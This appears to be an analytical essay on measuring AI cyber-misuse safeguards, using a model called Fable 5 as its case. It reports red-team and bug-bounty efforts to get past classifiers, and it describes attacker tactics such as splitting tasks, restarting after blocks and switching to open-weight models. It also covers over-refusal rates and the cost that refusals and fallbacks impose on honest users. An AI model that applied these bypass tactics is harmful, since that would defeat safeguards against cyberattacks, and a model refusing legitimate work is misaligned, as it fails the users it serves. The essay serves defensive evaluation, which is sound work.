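Measuring the harm to honest users requires pairing each harmful task with a legitimate one of similar length and content. An exploit could be paired with a maintainer's task of reproducing and fixing a crash, and password-stealing malware with a tool that moves a user's own passwords to a new browser. The test should also include ordinary tasks such as the booking website, but using only those would make the controls look nearly harmless.

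A provider with three controls might get results like these, which are invented:

| Condition | Harmful tasks completed | Attacker's cost per success | Matched legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80% | $13 | 90% |
| Network restriction only | 72% | $14 | 86% |
| Retry cap only | 64% | $16 | 84% |
| Detection and interruption only | 20% | $50 | 87% |
| All three | 15% | $67 | 78% |
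| All three, against testers who know them | 40% | $150 | 78% |
| Best open-weight model | 60% | $10 | Not applicable |

Suppose that the model completes 12% of the tasks with one answer and no code execution. Testers who know the controls still complete 40% (sixth row), so the controls have not almost broken the loop, even though the 15% in the fifth row is close to 12%. An attacker can also switch to the open-weight model and complete 60%, for less money. If every attacker did so, the controls would reduce attackers' success by 20 percentage points, while reducing success on matched legitimate work by 12 points. The provider might still want the controls, but the case for them is much weaker than if they had reduced attackers' success from 80% to 15%.

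### Refusals of single prompts

Providers commonly report how often a model refuses harmful prompts. Anthropic's system card contains both this measure and a test on whole tasks, and the two give very different impressions of Fable 5:

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful prompts on which the model gave no harmful help | 96.94% | 97.46% |
| Offensive cyber tasks completed by an automated attacker | 5% | 57% |

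Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on single prompts, but on whole tasks the attacker succeeded against it less than a tenth as often. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts covered 16 policy areas and the tasks covered only hacking. But a single-prompt test can't measure what happens when a user divides the work, returns with an error message or tries again after a refusal, and a model could refuse every explicit request for malware yet still debug it one correction at a time.

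Single-prompt tests are an equally poor measure of the burden on honest users. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, yet up to 5% of its sessions triggered a fallback, in which Fable 5 hands the request to Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, so the test presumably doesn't count a fallback as a refusal.

### Testers who know the controls

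Attackers who know how the controls work should do at least as well as attackers with the same resources who don't, because they can always ignore what they know. A test without adaptive testers therefore gives only an upper bound on protection against informed attackers. Adaptive testing lowers that bound, but actual protection may be lower still, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea than the testers did.

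Measured protection also depends on how many attempts a test allows. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed 6.7% of the time, so the safeguards would appear to stop 93% of attacks in a test that allowed one attempt. The report gives its figure when discussing prompt injection, and the rate for malicious users may differ.

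Adaptive testers need to be able to restart after a block, automate their attempts and use other models, because attackers can do all three. They should report how much effort each successful attempt took and share the method only with the provider.

### The tests of Fable 5

Anthropic's best-known result comes from a test without adaptive attackers. The Hacker News reports that in an internal evaluation, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of handing them over, and did not try to evade the classifiers. The model made no progress on the offensive tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports this as a success rate of zero.

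That zero is an upper bound on protection, and it applies to a setting that many customers don't use. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request, so the attacker loses only the difference between the two models. Anthropic measured the underlying model without safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, and its results suggest how large that difference is:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
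|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for an older version of Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average stages reached out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known vulnerabilities | 83.8% | 78.1% |

With an immediate handover, an attacker would lose nearly everything on the Firefox task and very little on CyberGym. Any safeguards on Opus 4.8 itself would increase the loss.

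A handover isn't always immediate. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. That is early compared with the limit of 300 turns, but an agent repairing the five-fault program would usually have finished long before turn 27. The average also doesn't show how late some flags came, since flagging half the runs on the first turn and half on the 53rd would give the same figure. Anthropic doesn't report which of the 16 stages the agent had reached when the flag came, which would better show whether it came in time.

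For adaptive tests, Anthropic wrote a set of tasks that included exploiting vulnerabilities, building ransomware and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would indicate a block or refusal and not a lack of ability. Several groups then tried to get the tasks done:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
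| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two successes, each limited to one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| AISI | Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some runs of several harmful steps, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch version | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
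| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No successes |

No tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that unblocks most or all harmful cyber tasks. 10a Labs also found that the classifiers responded to an attack's overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. Providers need this ability when each correction looks harmless.

The most useful result comes from an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training that could go back or start again after a block and divide a task into smaller pieces. Under its direction, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 57%, both with their default safeguards. Fable 5 completed 5%, which Anthropic doesn't consider a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

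However, the 5% result shows only whether the blocks hold on these tasks, not how much ability they keep from attackers. If weaker models can usually do the work, an attacker blocked on Fable 5 can switch to one of them. To measure how much ability the blocks withhold, the automated attacker would need tasks that only the strongest models can do, such as most of the Firefox exploits.

The bug bounty is weaker evidence about Fable 5 than its 1,000 hours suggest, because participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8. The safeguards were similar, but Opus 4.8 used a different probe trained on the same data. Attempts averaged 36 seconds, which suggests that most were quick. Participants had no API access to automate their attacks and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They could use other models, but unlike real attackers, they had to have the tested model do the key intellectual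 work.

AISI's findings are the most worrying because its testers made progress so quickly. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI was still extending its method when Fable 5 launched. It warned that the time it spent, which included adapting its own tools to long agent tasks, doesn't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them take enough time and resources to develop that it can catch them before attackers use them at scale. The published tests mainly measure how long it takes to find a working jailbreak. A full test of that aim would also measure how quickly the company notices one.

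The US government also tested the safeguards before launch. Anthropic says all the testers together spent thousands of hours testing them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls on both models because of the bypass Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. It argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The announcement doesn't include figures from those tests.

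### Rating a failure

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four axes:

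| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works within a try or two |
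| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but not lower it.

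Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been rated serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon bypass would presumably also score at or near zero, since weaker models could do the same.

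This reasoning also makes an open-weight comparison necessary in the test protocol, and it keeps attention on failures that give attackers something new. But it underrates one of the main dangers of the execution loop, which is that it can replace a skilled human. The draft gives high scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts and not only novices, so a jailbreak that lets a beginner debug ordinary malware would score low on that axis.

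The baseline also includes other companies' models, so if every provider leaves the same gap, each can rate its own failure as harmless. The scale rates only failures that someone has found and reported, so a provider with no serious failures on record may have had weak testers.

### Evidence for monitoring and access control

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published in August 2026, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It groups current safeguards into five practices on three levels. Training-data filtering and later training apply to the model, while monitoring and access control apply to its deployment. Pre-deployment evaluation falls under governance because its results inform release conditions and the design and later refinement of the other safeguards. Most loop-level controls are forms of monitoring or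 access control, so under this scheme the evidence that they work should come partly from evaluations before release and partly from use.

There is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a key challenge for policymakers. The report adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Most public results on monitoring are detector benchmarks, which measure whether a system recognises misuse but not whether the attack then ended. Anthropic's test of its three access tiers measured what an approved customer can do, but not how many attackers would get approval. A provider could measure that by hiring testers to apply under false pretences and counting how many it approves.

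AISI divides safeguards into three groups: those that act on use of the system, those that control who can access it, and those that keep the first two effective over time. It recommends planning to reassess safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks can make a sound safeguard inadequate. The June tests are also out of date because Anthropic has since replaced the classifier and allowed some searching for vulnerabilities on Fable 5.1.

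AISI also suggests feeding test results into a model that estimates how much the added effort discourages misuse in practice. A provider could then set a limit on acceptable risk, watch for new jailbreaks through a bounty or continuous testing, and tighten the safeguards if the estimate exceeds the limit. The least certain input is probably how many attackers give up when an attack takes five days instead of one, because testers can't measure that in a closed environment.

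### Evidence that would justify the claim

A provider should have everything in the left column below before it claims to have broken the loop for a particular kind of attack. The right column lists what Anthropic has published about Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

| Evidence needed | Published for Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| A requirement set before testing, with the attacker's skill, time and budget | Classifiers should withstand several days of attack by top experts |
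| Completion of the same tasks by the same model with the controls off | Mythos 5's scores on capability tests; for the robustness tasks, scores for older models |
| Completion with one answer and no code execution | None in the system card |
| Results for each control alone and for all together | A combined result for refusals and classifiers |
| Completion close to the one-answer level by testers who know the controls, can automate and can restart | 5% for the automated attacker, without a one-answer level to compare it with |
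| The agent's progress when the provider intervened, including the slowest cases | An average of 27 turns on ExploitBench |
| Completion across the whole service, including any fallback model | 57% for Opus 4.8, tested separately |
| Completion by the best open-weight model in a well-tuned scaffold | None for these tasks; Kimi K2.7 reproduced the Amazon demonstration |
| Loss on matched legitimate tasks | Refusals of single harmless prompts, and general benchmarks |
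| Repetition by outsiders, and after each major change | Interim findings from AISI, short tests by several companies, and CAISI's view of the new classifier |
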